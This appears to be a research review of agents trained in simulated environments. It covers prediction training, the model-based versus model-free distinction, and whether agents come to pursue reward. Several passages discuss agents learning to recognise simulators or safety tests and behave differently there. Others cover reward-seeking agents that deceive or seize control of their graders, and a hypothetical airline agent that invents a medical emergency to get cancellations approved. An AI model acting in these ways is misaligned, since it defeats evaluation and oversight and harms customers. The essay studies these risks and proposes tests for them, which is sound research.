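| Policy | Simulator | Real environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks the fare rules | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Never checks them | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Skips the check only in the simulator | 90% | 80% | 85% |

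Suppose a simulator fails to enforce rules that apply in the real environment. If all training is simulated, an agent that never checks the rules earns as much as one that skips the check only in the simulator, so training doesn't reward telling the environments apart. If training also includes real steps, an agent that can tell them apart does best. Real experience would correct the exploitation in an agent that can't distinguish the two, but could teach an agent that can to recognise the simulator. This incentive is only theoretical, and it disappears if the simulator enforces the rules properly.

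Models could also learn to recognise tests from reading about safety tests during pretraining, or from executable environments, which contain artificial companies and customers too. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within a few months from almost zero to close to the level of American models. Training in simulated environments spread over the same period, but the timing alone can't separate its effect from those of larger models and other changes in training.

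A direct test would be to train copies of one agent on the same tasks, some in a simulator, some in the real environment and some in both. Researchers could then measure how well each copy distinguishes new real transcripts from simulated ones, and whether its behaviour changes when only the signs of simulation change. Both measurements are needed because an agent may recognise a simulator without behaving differently in it.

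## What agents' reasoning and internal states show about planning

When the airline agent cancels a booking without checking the fare rules, it may be acting from habit, or because it predicts that the cancellation will go through. To act on a prediction, it needs a world model that it can use when choosing an action. Whether it learns one depends partly on how developers combine training to act with training to predict.

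### Three ways to combine acting and prediction

DreamGym and the airline system use a separate simulator, which developers discard after training. GRPO trains the agent only on the tokens it generates, so the agent is not rewarded for predicting the simulator's replies. The agent can therefore learn the information about airlines in the simulator's weights only through those replies and the behaviour they reward.

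Developers can instead train the same model to predict an environment's replies and later to act in that environment. Li and colleagues list three advantages: the agent needs no second model when in use, it can work where no simulator exists, and its representations for predicting and acting can develop together.

Prediction can also be an added loss during ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks as usual, and training minimises

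$$L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda L_{\text{WM}},$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual loss on the agent's actions, $L_{\text{WM}}$ is a penalty for poor predictions of the replies it received, and $\lambda$ sets how much prediction counts.

Most experiments with shared weights or an added loss use replies from real or executable environments, so they test whether learning to predict improves the agent, not whether training in a simulated environment does. In all three arrangements, the agent starts with some ability to predict because its pretraining data included many web pages and terminal logs.

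### Practising prediction before acting

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model only to predict an environment's reply, given a history and an action. The training involved no tool calls. The team then tested the model as an agent without further training. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval. On WideSearch, its item F1 rose from 33.4 to 46.2. Reinforcement learning in the fictional search worlds had raised the same starting model's item F1 to 50.3, so prediction training alone produced most of that gain.

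The team also examined the reasoning the model wrote before acting on Terminal-Bench. When the model explicitly predicted the environment's next state in this reasoning, it was correct 78.3 per cent of the time after the training, up from 69.9 per cent before.

One task asks the agent to set up a mailing list using Postfix, which receives and routes email, and Mailman, which manages subscriptions. Postfix should pass messages sent to the list's address on to Mailman. Both versions of the model set this route in `transport_maps`, but Postfix rejected the address as an unknown user. The original model predicted that Postfix chooses a route before it checks the recipient, so the routing setting should have been enough. It kept changing routing and alias settings until it ran out of time. The trained model predicted that Postfix would reject an unknown recipient before looking at the route. It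 added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients, `local_recipient_maps`, and passed every test.

The trained model predicts correctly and acts on its prediction. But the example could equally show only that the model had learned one more fact about Postfix. The accuracy figures are similarly ambiguous because they cover only turns with an explicit prediction, and the two models may have made those predictions in different situations.

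The Qwen Team calls the rise in accuracy direct evidence that the agent improved by predicting before it acts. But it also notes that prediction exercises reasoning, knowledge, instruction following and long-context handling, any of which could help an agent. The team reports no comparison with a matched model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on other problems.

### Controls for exposure and general reasoning

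*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) offers a better control. The agent attempts tasks in the environment, and the researchers split its rollouts into single steps. For each step, the agent reasons about an action and predicts the next observation. A separate model converts the prediction and the real observation into embeddings, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the two are close enough and 0 otherwise. The researchers then train the agent on these rewards with GRPO. This stage uses no information about whether the agent completed its tasks.

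The control agent trained on the same data for the same amount of time but was rewarded only for using the right output format. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, the text-based household, and by Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Format reward only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Prediction reward | 32.6 | 38.8 |
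| Task reward only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Prediction reward, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Rewarding correct predictions clearly added to any benefit from exposure to the environment or practice with the format. The difference between the last two rows is harder to attribute to the rewards, because the agent with both rewards also had an extra stage of training.

A general improvement in reasoning is also an unlikely explanation, because neither of the two prediction-trained models improved on any of six tests of general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, science and programming. Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.4 on the mathematics test MATH-500 both before and after the training. The models' learning seems to have been specific to the environments.

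The predictions themselves improved. Human annotators, who did not know which model had written each prediction, judged whether it contained everything critical to the task. The share judged to contain it all rose from 11 to 67 per cent in the household environment and from 13 to 61 per cent in customer service. On τ²-Bench, invalid tool calls fell from 24.9 to 8.8 per cent of all calls. The results do not show whether the agent avoided invalid calls by predicting the error each time or had simply learned which calls work.

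Training a model to predict observations can make it a worse agent if the training emphasises exact wording. Supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the real observations word for word lowered the models' success rates to 2.8 per cent on ALFWorld and 27.9 per cent on τ²-Bench, below those of the untrained models.

### Shared weights compared with a separate world model

In *Dyna-Think*, which also compared shared weights with a separate world model, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) shortened the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, on computer tasks. They used GPT-4o to keep only the parts that led to the chosen action or simulated its effects. Qwen2.5-32B, trained to imitate the shortened reasoning, completed 22.6 per cent of 174 desktop tasks from OSWorld, against 20.9 per cent when trained to imitate the full reasoning. It also wrote about half as many tokens, so much of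 the removed reasoning was probably unnecessary.

They then collected 116 rollouts from this agent on real desktop software and tried several ways of using them:

| Further training | OSWorld | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 26.9 |
| Imitating successful rollouts | 23.2 | 28.4 |
| The same, plus rollouts from a separate world model | 24.1 | 20.9 |
| Predicting the next state, then imitating successful rollouts | 25.9 | 34.9 |
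| Learning from critiques of its predictions, then imitating successful rollouts | 26.6 | 32.8 |

On OSWorld, next-state prediction beats the separate world model by only about three tasks. On WindowsAgentArena, which tests the agents on an operating system absent from their training, it leads by 14 points. That favours shared weights, although the separate world model was trained on 116 rollouts and is weak compared with the simulators of DreamGym or the Qwen Team. GPT-4o also wrote the critiques, so the agent in the last row had help from a stronger model.

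Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the simulations in the agents' reasoning matched what happened next. Accuracy was 46.6 per cent for the agent that only imitated successful rollouts and 55.7 per cent for the one trained with critiques. Across tasks, the correlation between accuracy and success ranged from 0.32 to 0.45 for the five models examined. This is weak evidence that accurate prediction causes success, because some tasks are likely to be easier both to predict and to complete.

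### Prediction as an added loss

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced PaW, which adds prediction to reinforcement learning by training on the same rollouts, without a separate stage. The weight on prediction falls as the agent's rewards rise, so it is highest while the agent is failing.

Many tokens in an observation, such as those in a random product code, are impossible to predict. PaW reduces their effect on training by replacing the usual loss, $-\log p$, with $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. This shrinks the size of the gradient on that token's score from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, so at a probability of 0.01 it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. PaW also stops training on a token once its probability exceeds 0.2. The method therefore teaches the agent roughly what to expect and does not try to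 produce an accurate simulator.

Lu, Lin and colleagues also trained agents on corrupted versions of the prediction task. These are the success rates of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| With real observations to predict | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| With observations shuffled between actions | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| With random tokens to predict | 69.8 | 60.8 |

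The shuffled version contains the same text, so familiarity with the environment's language explains little of the gain. To get most of the gain, the agent has to learn which observation follows which action. This makes PaW the clearest evidence that learning an environment's dynamics improves a policy. The gain was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter agent, which rose from 77.6 to 80.6 per cent on ALFWorld and from 66.5 to 70.5 on WebShop.

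PaW's agents do not use a simulator or plan with imagined rollouts when they act. Prediction training must therefore have improved the policy itself, perhaps by giving the model better internal representations of the environment. Any planning would have to happen inside the network or in the agent's ordinary reasoning, and the experiments did not test for either.

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method, training agents to predict what a real terminal prints. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 2.7 to 5.2 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.2 to 10.8 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one. With this training, an agent that had already imitated about 15,000 expert rollouts succeeded just one more time in 445 attempts on that benchmark, but improved by 10 points on tasks like those in its training.

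The weight on prediction has to stay small. Shrivastava and colleagues used 0.05. At 0.2, some agents collapsed into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

### Whether a stated prediction drives the choice

An agent might write a prediction and then choose its action for other reasons. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested how much predictions contribute. They ran three open models, none specially trained in prediction, on ALFWorld. At each decision, the model wrote a note predicting the result of every candidate action. It then used each action's note to score that action, and the program picked the highest-scoring one. Chen and Chen varied only the notes.

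With no notes, the models chose the best action in 67.7 to 85.3 per cent of 1,590 decisions. Notes containing the true next observation raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, and notes attaching true observations to the wrong actions lowered it by about 11. The models clearly used the notes, but notes containing their own predictions changed accuracy by only −1.2 to +0.1 points.

Sometimes predicting an action's result made the agent's choice worse. In one household task, Llama-3.1-8B was standing at a bin where it had just seen the CD it needed. It correctly preferred to pick up the CD until it predicted the result of going to the bin. The prediction described arriving and finding the CD, although the environment would actually have replied "Nothing happens." This raised the score of the useless move above that of picking up the CD.

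The same kind of prediction did help over whole tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.3 per cent of 134 games with its own predictions and 81.3 per cent without them, even though about two-thirds of the target objects it predicted were not there. Notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place recovered 6 of these 9 percentage points, so much of the benefit came from reminding the agent of its earlier observations.

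An agent's written predictions can thus affect its choices without being accurate, and can help without giving it new information. One could test whether the prediction in the mail-server agent's reasoning affected its choice by replacing the prediction with its opposite and seeing whether the agent still edits the table of recipients. The Qwen Team does not report such a test.

### Plans inside a model-free agent

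In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) carried out this kind of check on an agent that writes no reasoning. The agent is a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. It is model-free in the usual sense, since it learned from rewards and has no separate component that predicts the next state. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

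The researchers looked for plans by training linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. From the activity for each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction. Their predictions were far better than those of probes given only the board. The predicted moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before starting, the plan the probes decoded became more accurate.

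The researchers then edited the plans in levels built with a short route and a longer one. They changed the network's activity so that it represented the agent as never using the short route and as starting along the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer of the network, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's path succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random edits.

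These edits show that the represented plans help determine the agent's actions. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the agent appears to drop a blocked route for a better one. The setup also suits this kind of analysis, because Sokoban's rules are deterministic, the whole board is visible, and the network's memory has the same grid layout as the puzzle and updates three times before every move. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

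The evidence for language models does not include such edits. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on example plans and found that probes could predict from its internal activity whether an action was valid. On unfamiliar kinds of problem, the probes still worked, but the best model's planning performance collapsed. The model evidently could not turn the information into good plans on these problems, and the researchers did not show that it used the information even on familiar ones.

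### A proof that general agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) approaches the question mathematically. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent can see the full state and reach any state from any other. Each goal given to the agent is a sequence of steps to complete in order. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

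They prove that anyone who can observe which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose that a lever sometimes opens a door. An experimenter offers the agent two incompatible goals: make the door open at most 30 times in 100 pulls, or more than 30 times. The agent's choice shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely. By changing the number 30 until the choice switches, the experimenter can estimate the probability that the lever works. If the true probability is $P$, the error of the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

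$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, a probability of 0.5 can be off by at most 0.075. For a probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.015, which is larger than the probability. So even a very capable agent could treat a tool failure as impossible when it occurs on 1 per cent of calls.

The result does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which Richens and colleagues prove need no world model. They also state that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent cannot fully see, which is closer to a language-model agent's situation.

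The theorem is still hard to apply to current agents, because nobody has shown that they meet its condition on success across the required goals. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites it to support the idea that an agent that can predict feedback should do no worse than one that cannot. However, the theorem implies that a competent agent has a world model, not that having a world model makes an agent competent, and the Llama agent at the bin did worse after making a prediction.

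### Simulated training compared with real training

The theorem concerns the environment in which the agent succeeds. If an agent is competent only in an airline simulator that rarely enforces the fare rules, its policy would encode the simulator's lenient rules rather than the airline's. Having a world model therefore doesn't protect an agent from errors in the simulator it was trained in.

Ordinary reinforcement learning may also do little to improve an agent's predictions. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO alone in real terminals, its success on held-out tasks rose from 34.2 to 54.9 per cent, but its ability to predict terminal output barely changed. Agents trained against separate simulators usually learn from the same kind of reward, so they too could become much better at acting without becoming better at predicting. However, the measurement covers only the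 text of the replies, and an agent could still learn to make better use of what it already predicts.

No published experiment appears to compare planning in otherwise identical agents trained in simulated and real environments. The closest is the Qwen Team's comparison of fictional search with live search, in which the agent trained in simulation opened more pages. It may have predicted that the snippets would be incomplete, or it may have opened pages out of habit. Researchers could test this by telling both agents that each snippet now contains the full text of its page. An agent that considers what a page would add should then stop opening pages, while one that acts from habit would continue.

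## Whether these agents count as model-based, and what follows for risk

Reinforcement learning is model-based if it uses a world model to learn or to choose actions, and model-free otherwise. Dyna is easy to classify as model-based because it contains its own world model. The airline agent is harder to classify because its simulator was a separate commercial model that is not used after training. Its classification depends on which of four criteria one applies. The same is true of the two arrangements in which the agent itself learns to predict, either before it learns to act or through an added loss.

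### Four criteria

One criterion is how the agent learned. Sutton counts improving a policy on simulated experience as planning, even if the agent acts on the result much later. Alver and Precup define planning more generally as any procedure that takes a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better according to the model. Training with GRPO against a simulator fits this definition. They also count methods that receive a finished model instead of learning one as model-based, so using a ready-made simulator such as o4-mini doesn't disqualify a method. *DynaWeb* describes its method as "genuine model-based reinforcement learning", in contrast to systems that use a simulated web only to guide the next click.

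By this criterion, the agents in DreamGym, *DynaWeb* and the airline system are all model-based. An agent that learns to predict through an added loss is not model-based, because its rollouts come from the real environment. The criterion therefore includes some agents that never practised prediction. It would also include every robot that learns by PPO in a physics engine, though roboticists usually call such training model-free.

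A second criterion is whether the agent uses a model when it acts, as in decision-time planning. Dyna instead does background planning, which Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, defines as planning that does not immediately improve the next decision. The argument for counting only decision-time planning is that a trained Dyna agent looks up stored values just as a model-free agent does, so two agents with the same values act identically, however they acquired them. Two neuroscience papers, *Goals and Habits in the Brain* and *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, accordingly describe Dyna as a model-based system that trains a model-free one.

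Alver and Precup count both decision-time and background planners as model-based, but they identify a practical difference. A decision-time planner can improve on its trained policy during a test, while a background planner needs new interaction with the task to improve.

The airline agent is model-free by this criterion if it cancels a booking without predicting the result. If it writes a prediction and uses it to choose an action, as the Qwen agent appeared to do with the mail server, it is model-based for that decision. The same agent could therefore be model-based on one turn and model-free on the next. Developers could keep the simulator after training and have it predict the results of several candidate actions. The agent and simulator would then together form a decision-time planner.

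A third criterion is whether the simulator is part of the agent or part of its environment. Since GRPO treats real and simulated replies alike, an external simulator is by this criterion an inaccurate environment, and an agent that learns from it by PPO or GRPO is model-free. This also classifies the physics-engine case as roboticists would expect. The weakness is that the boundary depends on what one calls the agent. The simulator is outside the agent if the agent is the network that developers release, but inside it if the agent is the whole system that learns, as in Dyna.

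The last criterion is what the network computes. A model-free algorithm can produce a network that plans, as Bush and colleagues' Sokoban player suggests. The pseudonymous writer gwern gives a simpler example in the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*. A network that receives no input learns to pull the left of two levers because only that one gives a reward. If someone swaps the levers after training has stopped, the network keeps pulling the left one. A recurrent network, which has a memory, receives its reward history. After the same swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches to the other, although its weights are frozen.

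gwern's explanation is that the second network has learned to estimate the probability of a swap. Suppose the better lever pays 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent, and the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 1,000. A failure is four times as likely after a swap, so five failures in a row multiply the odds by $4^5=1{,}024$ and make a swap slightly more likely than not. But gwern adds that a one-line rule that counts past rewards could replace the network. The rule would also change levers, without representing anything about swaps, so the change does not prove that a network contains a model. A language-model agent resembles the recurrent network in that it can read its own history.

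| Criterion | Separate simulator | Learns to predict, then to act | Prediction as an added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | Model-based | Model-free, unless its own predictions supply experience | Model-free |
| Decision time | Model-free, unless the agent predicts results before choosing | The same | The same |
| Agent's boundary | Model-free | Model-based if the agent uses its predictions | The same |
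| Internal mechanism | Depends on what the network computes | The same | The same |

### The changed-goal test

The A–B–goal chain shows how these criteria affect behaviour. Suppose state A now also has an exit that gives an immediate reward of 0.5. The goal still gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so moving to B is worth 0.9 and a trained agent prefers it. The goal's reward then drops to 0, which the agent discovers by starting at B and moving to the goal. It has not returned to A since the change.

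A decision-time planner that returns to A uses its updated model to compare the two options. Moving to B is now worth 0 and the exit is worth 0.5, so it takes the exit immediately. A Dyna agent still has a stored value of 0.9 for moving to B. One simulated step from A, with a learning rate of 1, replaces this with $0+0.9\times 0=0$, and the agent then takes the exit too. A model-free agent has no record that A leads to B, so its stored value falls only after it actually moves from A to B again. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would need six such moves before the value dropped below 0.5, even if it already valued B at zero.

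GRPO could take even longer. If the policy chooses B in 99 per cent of rollouts, the chance that a group of sixteen includes at least one exit is $1-0.99^{16}$, or about 15 per cent. The other groups provide no training signal, because every rollout earns zero. The agent would need about seven groups on average, or more than a hundred fresh rollouts, to get its first useful comparison.

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this idea into a general test for learning algorithms. In their small maze, one exit pays 4 and the other pays 2. After the agent has learned this, the better exit drops to 1, and the agent trains only in the area around it, behind a one-way passage. The question is whether the agent then heads for the other exit from the middle of the maze. A method that learned a model and planned with it thoroughly did so immediately. Sarsa, a model-free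 method, lost the equivalent of about 14,900 training steps before it adapted. A method with the same kind of model, but which updated only the value of its current state, lost about 1,700.

Having a model is therefore not enough for an agent to adapt. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) compared three simple model-based methods that learned the original task equally fast. Only one, which updated the values of randomly chosen states as Dyna does, adapted to the changed reward. Another updated only the current state, so its values for the rest of the maze never reflected the change. The third predicted two steps ahead, but its predictions held only if the agent kept following its old policy. These two ended up mostly moving back and forth, and received less reward than Sarsa, which kept going to the exit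 that now gave a reward of 1.

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two model-based systems that use neural networks, and found that both adapted poorly. A modified Dyna with a simple linear model passed the test, but a version with neural networks did not. Knowing that a system is model-based is therefore not enough to predict how it will respond to a change.

People can pass the test without doing all their planning at the moment of choice. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Otto and colleagues, 2018), 24 people played a thief who enters a building, chooses one of two rooms and looks for money there. They then revisited only the rooms, where the amounts had changed in some rounds. Brain scans taken while they rested showed signs that they were replaying earlier parts of the game. Participants with stronger signs of replay were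 more likely to change their choice at the entrance, as expected if people do something like Dyna's simulated steps.

After enough simulated steps, a Dyna agent's choices can be indistinguishable from those of an agent that plans at decision time. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, a Dyna variant that replayed 10,000 remembered steps behaved identically to full planning. The timing of changes in behavior is more informative than the choices themselves. *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* notes that replay can explain changes between phases minutes apart, but would struggle to explain flexibility from one trial to the next.

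### Frozen weights and a discarded simulator

An agent released with frozen weights and without its simulator cannot make the Dyna adjustment, because it can neither generate the step from A nor update its policy. Its developers could make the adjustment by keeping the simulator, describing the new situation in the simulator's prompt and retraining the agent. Until then, any change in the agent's behaviour would have to come from its input and how it processes that input.

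Suppose the airline agent has learned to offer travel vouchers for cancelled flights because customers accept them more often than a small cash refund. Its instructions now include a notice that hotels and airlines no longer honour vouchers issued this year. A capable language model could reason that the voucher would be worthless to the customer and offer the refund instead. It would then pass the changed-goal test without new training.

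This would still not show that the agent had planned. It might have learned a general habit of avoiding whatever a notice describes as invalid. A participant in *when is reward ever the optimization target* similarly argues that a model-free system can follow a new goal without predicting anything, if the current goal is part of its input and it generalises well from past examples.

A better test would make the agent combine several facts. The notice could mention only that a payment company has closed, while a separate document shows that this company issues the vouchers. The habit of avoiding invalid items would not help, because nothing describes the vouchers as invalid. Researchers should also run the test on the model before simulated training. If it already passes, the ability did not come from the simulator. If the trained agent does worse, training has replaced some reasoning with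 habit.

### Planning and competence in new situations

The classification matters because of an argument about risk. When circumstances change, an agent that acts from habit fails, while one that predicts the consequences of its actions can find a new route to the same goal. This makes the second agent more dangerous if training has given it the wrong goal. Suppose two airline agents have learned to get cancellations through by any means, and are then used on a site that enforces the fare rules. The habitual agent keeps submitting the same request and fails. The planning agent predicts the refusal and invents a medical emergency for the customer, because the rules allow cancellations for that reason.

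Alver and Precup provide some evidence for the claim about competence. They trained small neural-network agents to cross grids with patches of lava, then tested them on new grids. The decision-time planner did significantly better than the background planners at every level of difficulty. Part of its lead may have come from training, because simulated experience also slowed the background planners' learning on the original grids. One that learned only from simulated experience sometimes failed to reach good performance on them. The advantage at test time also requires a model that can predict at least a few steps of the new task.

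Zhao likewise found that decision-time planning improved performance outside the training tasks. However, most planners that use a generative model to propose target states pursue those targets even when no sequence of actions could reach them. Zhao calls this delusional planning and describes it as a safety risk. Adding a component that learned to reject impossible targets significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

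An agent that plans with a wrong model can therefore be persistent without being competent. If the airline kept its lenient simulator and used it to choose actions, the agent would cancel immediately every time and fail on most real tasks, as it would if it had learned the habit in training. Correcting the simulator would correct the planning agent from its next decision, while an agent that had learned the habit in training would need more training.

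Developers also want agents with the right goal to be more competent in new situations. The argument therefore supports concern about planning only if there is also some reason to expect a wrong goal. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the wrong goal usually proposed is reward itself.

### Whether the agent pursues reward

de Font Reaulx separates two roles that reward could play. It could supply the signal that updates an agent, or it could be what the agent tries to obtain. An agent that pursues reward itself would prefer a high grade without a completed task to a completed task without the grade. Such an agent would have a reason to deceive its grader or take control of it.

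In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, optimize for reward. Reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its network was probably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its responses to rubbish and bins. The update doesn't require the robot to represent reward or have it as a goal. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

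Turner analysed only model-free policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, but expected similar conclusions for many model-based ones. Agents trained in simulators are model-free by the boundary criterion and model-based by the training criterion. GRPO's update is the same in either case, so Turner's argument about the update holds for simulated training as much as for real training, however the agents are classified.

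gwern's objection is that the argument covers the training algorithm and not everything that the algorithm can produce. The network with the two levers came from a model-free algorithm, yet it responded to changes in reward after training had ended. In gwern's view it had become a model-based learner that pursues reward. The opposite can happen too, since developers often compress the results of expensive planning into a cheap rule. How an agent learned therefore does not determine whether it pursues reward.

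Another contributor to the discussion offers two systems as clear cases of selecting for reward. The first is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The second is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that compares moves by estimating how likely each is to lead to a win. Turner agrees that a search optimises reward if it scores outcomes by the reward itself, but says that AlphaZero's search does not, because it relies on a network's learned estimates. They agree about how AlphaZero works, so their dispute is over whether pursuing an estimate of reward counts as pursuing reward.

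The neuroscientist Seth Herd accepts Turner's argument for simple model-free systems but expects capable agents that plan to pursue reward. People are a difficult case for this view because they plan and learn from reward, yet many would refuse a machine that gave them a lifetime of simulated pleasure, and some die to protect others. Herd replies that people do pursue reward but estimate it badly, and that a better planner would pursue it more consistently. Herd supports this prediction about future systems with theory rather than experiments.

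Language models also weaken one of Turner's original arguments. Turner assumed that an agent would form other aims before it had any concept of reward. A language model's pretraining text already covers reward, graders and reinforcement learning, so the model could reason about how to satisfy a grader early in its training as an agent, and that training could strengthen the reasoning. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

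### Whether goal-directed means model-based

Psychologists distinguish habits, which a familiar situation triggers, from goal-directed behaviour, which depends on knowing what an action will lead to. In *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi asked whether this is the same as the distinction between model-free and model-based learning. One noughts-and-crosses player might search through possible moves, while another looks up each position in a table. They could play identical games, but only the first could adapt if the rules changed.

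Rohin Shah, whose work had prompted the question, replied that model-based agents are typically goal-directed but that strong model-free agents usually are too. Shah's examples include OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which learned to play complex video games without an explicit model. A simpler case is a program that gets out of a maze by always following the wall on its right. It seems to pursue the exit, yet it is hard to find a model in it. Shah sees goal-directedness as a matter of degree. If that is right, classifying the airline agent as model-free would not be evidence that it lacks goals.

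Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* classifies risks by what an AI pursues instead of by how it learned. It describes three hypothetical agents: one seeks reward for the whole episode, another seeks reward only for its current action, and a third seeks to have developers keep using it, even if that means less reward. When the only reward comes at the end, as in the airline system, the first two behave identically in training. They could behave differently in use, because taking control of anything important requires many coordinated actions, and an agent that seeks reward only for its current action has less reason to coordinate with its later ones.

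Redwood Research also points out that an agent can behave as if it wanted reward without reasoning about reward each time, because training can turn the results of such reasoning into habits. An agent that doesn't consult a model when it chooses an action could therefore still be a reward-seeker. After deployment, when there is no reward, such an agent might act as though it were still in training.

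### Where the reward prediction is

In the airline system, o4-mini generates both the replies and the grades, and the agent no longer has access to either kind of prediction after training. Developers can also discard the network that PPO uses to estimate future reward. The agent keeps only the changes that rewards made to its policy and whatever it can infer about grading from text it was trained on earlier.

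An agent trained in a simulated environment may be able to infer very little about how its simulator scores plans. The model that Liu and colleagues trained on simulated regulations could barely tell which of two plans its simulator would score higher, even though training had favoured the higher-scoring plans. Such an agent may have habits that exploit its grader, but it would have trouble planning to do so.

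Training the same weights to predict and to act changes this only if the predictions include reward. The Qwen Team's prediction training taught the model what a terminal or website would return. That could help the agent pursue any goal, but it did not teach the agent what a grader would reward. DreamGym's simulator predicts both the next page and the reward. If a developer later trained that simulator to act as an agent, its weights would already contain an estimate of the reward, and the agent could learn to use that estimate to choose actions. An added prediction loss is an intermediate case. It covers observations, but a message such as "order complete" may be so closely tied to reward that predicting the message amounts to predicting the reward.

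The risk therefore depends on what the agent's own weights can predict, whether its choices depend on those predictions, and whether those predictions include reward. Calling the agent model-based or model-free adds nothing once researchers know these facts, and it can mislead them before then, because someone who hears that an agent is model-based by training may assume that it plans. In *when is reward ever the optimization target*, one participant calls language models model-free, another strongly disagrees, and the first concludes that it would be better to discuss directly which properties lead to which behaviour.

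Researchers could apply the changed-goal test to reward by telling a trained agent that its grader now gives full marks to any transcript containing a certain phrase, while keeping the customer's request the same. An agent that pursues reward should write the phrase and neglect the request, while one that pursues the customer's goal should carry on as before. The agent might also write the phrase because it mistook the description for an instruction, so the researchers would need a second version in which the user explicitly asks for the task to come first. Comparing agents trained in simulated and real environments would show, as classifying the training method cannot, whether simulated training makes agents more likely to pursue reward.
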